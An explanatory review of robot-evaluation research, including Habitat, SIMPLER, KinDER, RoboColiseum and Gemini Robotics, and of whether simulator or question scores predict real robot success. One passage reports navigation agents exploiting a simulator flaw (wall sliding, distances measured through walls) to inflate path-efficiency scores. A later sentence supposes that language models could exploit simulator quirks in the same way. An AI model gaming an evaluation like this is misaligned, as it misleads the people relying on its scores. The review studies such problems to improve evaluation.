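The researchers tested the agents on a robot in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, with cardboard boxes as obstacles. They scanned three arrangements of the boxes and loaded the scans into Habitat, so each agent faced the same room in simulation and in reality. An attempt succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the target. The 405 attempts on the robot took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

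They also scored path efficiency. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled.

| | Habitat with its 2019 competition settings | Habitat after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the robot, success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation with the robot, path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order, path efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

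The correlation for success was so low partly because all but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in the simulator. Their simulated success rates were too similar to show which agents were better, even though their success rates on the robot varied widely.

The agents had also learned to exploit a flaw in Habitat. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas LoCoBot stops when it bumps into something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall, so an agent that slid round a corner could appear to have taken a route shorter than the shortest one possible.

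One agent, which estimated depth from ordinary camera images, had a path efficiency of 0.80 in the original simulator, compared with 0.81 for the top agent. On the robot, it scored 0.58 and ranked sixth of nine, while the top agent scored 0.74 and still ranked first.

Kadian and colleagues tuned the simulator by switching sliding on or off and trying 11 levels of random error in the agent's movements, then keeping the combination with the highest correlation. The best setting had no sliding and no random error, so the random error was probably a poor imitation of the robot's imperfect movements. Scan quality also affected the correlation, which fell by 23% when the researchers deleted 5% of the small triangles that made up the scanned surfaces.

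The tuned figures are somewhat too high, since they come from the best of 22 settings on the same nine agents and room. Nine agents is also a small sample, so by the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The evidence about sliding is stronger, because the researchers could see how the agents gained from it and why sliding would fail on a robot.

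### Testing real-world systems in a simulator

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving around them, because a slight difference in how a gripper touches a can may decide whether the can falls. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) took control systems trained on recordings of real robots and tested them in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. These systems had never trained in a simulator, so they could not have learned its flaws as the navigation agents had.

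The simulated arm has to move like the real one, so the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping until its gripper followed nearly the same path as the real one. The simulated images also have to resemble the real camera images the system learned from, so they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and took the objects' surface textures from photographs. They didn't try to copy everything exactly, because measuring properties such as each object's friction and centre of mass would take too much work.

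Li and colleagues also found fault with Pearson correlation. It marks down a simulator that ranks every system correctly if the scores don't fall on a straight line. When the systems are almost equally good, a little luck in the real tests can change it a lot. They therefore added a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each system, it takes all the systems that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, and finds the largest real difference in performance between them. The average of these differences is the MMRV, so lower is better:

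MMRV = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*v* is each system's largest difference, and *n* is the number of systems. Simulator X in the invented example swaps only A and B, which are 4 points apart on the real robot, so its MMRV is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 2 points. Simulator Y swaps only B and C, which are 36 points apart, so its MMRV is 18 points. An ordinary rank correlation would give both simulators 0.8, because each swaps one pair of neighbours.

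Over about 1,500 attempts with several openly available control systems, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between success in SIMPLER and success on the real robots. SIMPLER also reproduced how the systems reacted when conditions differed from those in training. This is good evidence that a simulator can rank control systems usefully without copying the world in detail. But the researchers matched SIMPLER to two set-ups for which recordings already existed, and they would have to match it again for another robot in another kitchen. They describe simulation as a way for developers to get quick feedback and don't want it to replace real tests.

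### Physical reasoning without the seeing

A robot that fails to put a book on a shelf may have misjudged the gap, but it may also have misunderstood the instruction or failed to see the book. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KinDER*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, tried to test only the physical part. Their benchmark has 25 simulated environments, each with endless variations, which cover five challenges:

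- Spatial relations, such as arranging objects around a bowl.
- Moving several objects without gripping them, such as sweeping a pile into a drawer.
- Using tools, such as a hook or a box for carrying things.
- Fitting things into tight spaces.
- Controlling motion, such as tossing an object over a barrier.

Systems can receive a list of the objects with their exact positions and sizes instead of a picture, so difficulty interpreting images need not hold them back. Huang and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight of the environments, and the table shows three of the methods. The planner searches for a sequence of skills engineers have written, such as picking up an object, and then works out the exact movements. GPT-5.2 chooses from the same skills after seeing a few example plans. The robot-control model π0.5 receives no ready-made skills, but the researchers trained it further on 100 demonstrations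 per task.

| Success (%) | Planner | GPT-5.2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a spot (2D, no obstacles) | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Press a button, sometimes with a stick (2D) | 99 | 44 | 53 |
| Put a block on a surface that another may be blocking (2D) | 8 | 7 | 50 |
| Pull a block out from among five others with a hook (2D) | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Move to a spot (3D, no obstacles) | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Move a box and two objects onto a table (3D) | 46 | 36 | 0 |
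| Put an object on a cramped shelf (3D) | 100 | 55 | 2 |
| Sweep five objects into a closed drawer (3D) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 57 | 43 | 32 |

The planner averaged 57%, the best of the 13 methods. Two of the eight tasks raise the averages because they only require moving across an empty space. Without them, the planner averages 43%, GPT-5.2 24% and π0.5 25%. The planner and GPT-5.2 nearly always failed the two flat tasks in which blocks push one another around. Both use the same skills, so the skills may have been more of a problem than how each method chose among them. Methods that learned by trial and error from scratch did worst, averaging 13% and 2%.

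Success on the drawer task fell with each step. A simple network that learned by copying the demonstrations opened the drawer 87% of the time and picked up the sweeping tool 74% of the time. It swept at least some of the objects in 22% of attempts and all of them in 14%, which was still the best result on that task. The planner also did worse on longer tasks. It solved the button task 99% of the time with one button, 26% with three and never with ten.

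These results come closer to measuring physical understanding than most robot tests, because failures of perception or language explain little of them. When given no example plans, GPT-5.2 averaged 34% with or without images. It is an old model by now, and stronger ones might plan better with the same skills.

The evidence that KinDER's simulator matches reality is thin. Huang and colleagues used an overhead camera to locate the objects and a real robot with wheels and an arm. They copied the scene into the simulator, planned the movements there, and had the real robot carry them out. This shows that a plan made in the simulator can work on a robot, but they report neither the robot's success rate nor a comparison of the 13 methods on it, so nobody can calculate a correlation like Kadian and colleagues'. They also chose the shelf task, which the planner solved every time in simulation. They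 did not test the pushing and sweeping tasks on the robot, although errors in simulated friction would matter most in those tasks.

### General models in control of robots

By late 2026, general-purpose models could control robots fairly well, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave leading models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

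The new scenes are a strength of this test, since a model can't pass by replaying the movements it practised. They are still new versions of the practised tasks, much like PHYRE's within-template puzzles, so a high score wouldn't show how well a model handles an unfamiliar kind of task. With 100 episodes, luck could move a score by about ten points either way. A high score would also be weak evidence of how well a model would control a physical G1, because the model could notice a quirk of the simulator while practising and write it into its notes, much as Habitat's agents learned to slide. Artificial Analysis had previewed a test with physical robot arms a month earlier, but this test simulates a humanoid, so comparing the two wouldn't show how well scores in simulation predict physical performance.

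A score like this also depends on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. A model that directs such a controller to walk to the table has to locate the table but doesn't have to keep the robot balanced.

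In an experiment on a real two-armed robot, a model's success depended heavily on how it controlled the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests when it controlled the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. On the simpler test, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to choose from ready-made movements described in text. Picking out the right object tests recognition at least as much as physics. Toropov's company, Toloka, sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

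In October 2026, the simulation platform RoboColiseum compared four leading models on the same tasks. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28%, nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra at 75.99%. All four models beat specialised robot-control systems at following instructions and spatial understanding, but lost to one such system, Paimon, at more complex handling, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

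The same article describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model had the dexterity to do the job but lacked the idea of using the handles, or the habit of applying it. In another trial, GPT-6 Astra fitted blocks into a box in all four arrangements when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without the record. In the two failures, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

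### What 96% in a car factory means

Google DeepMind's result comes from real robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest robot-control model in November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the model's trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One Gemini model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

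DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% comes from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. If it comes from 960 in 1,000, the true rate is close to 96%. If 96% is the success rate per bracket, the robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake only about two thirds of the time.

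The result is good evidence that the robot can grip and place these brackets in a working factory, since it doesn't depend on a simulator. It is weak evidence of physical understanding in the sense used here, which requires handling new situations. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, as saying that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the model and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. Further training on a job makes sense in a factory, but it means a high score may reflect practice with one set of parts.

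The model's results on other tasks vary much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the 200 or more tasks DeepMind tried. The new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75% of the time, and brushed rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. An earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks. The factory score alone would probably not have predicted the dustpan result.

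Success can also differ between tasks that seem to need the same knowledge. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's own figures for the model, which it released in July. With one type of hand, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in 36% of the time. Both tasks involve turning a bulb in a socket, but screwing it in also requires lining up the thread precisely, which a question about light bulbs wouldn't test.

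### Would a score on questions predict a robot's success?

Kadian et al. and Li et al. compared robots' performance on real tasks with performance on simulated copies of the same tasks. Neither they nor Huang et al. compared a model's score on questions, such as those in PhysBench or CLEVRER, with the same model's success on a real robot. The high correlations for SIMPLER and the tuned Habitat therefore don't support using question scores to choose a robot's control system.

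The results from RoboColiseum give some reason to doubt that scores in simulation predict how robots perform. The general models ranked above the specialised systems on spatial understanding but below them on pouring and opening doors, so the ranking depended on the skill tested. All of those tests involved controlling a simulated robot, and answering a written question is even less like handling real objects.

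A proper comparison would connect perhaps 20 vision-language models to the same robot through the same controls, and correlate their success at robot tasks with their scores on physical questions. It would also need their scores on unrelated questions, such as history or law. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so physics scores could correlate strongly with robot success even if knowing physics made no difference. If the history scores predicted success just as well, the physics questions would not help in choosing a model to control a robot.
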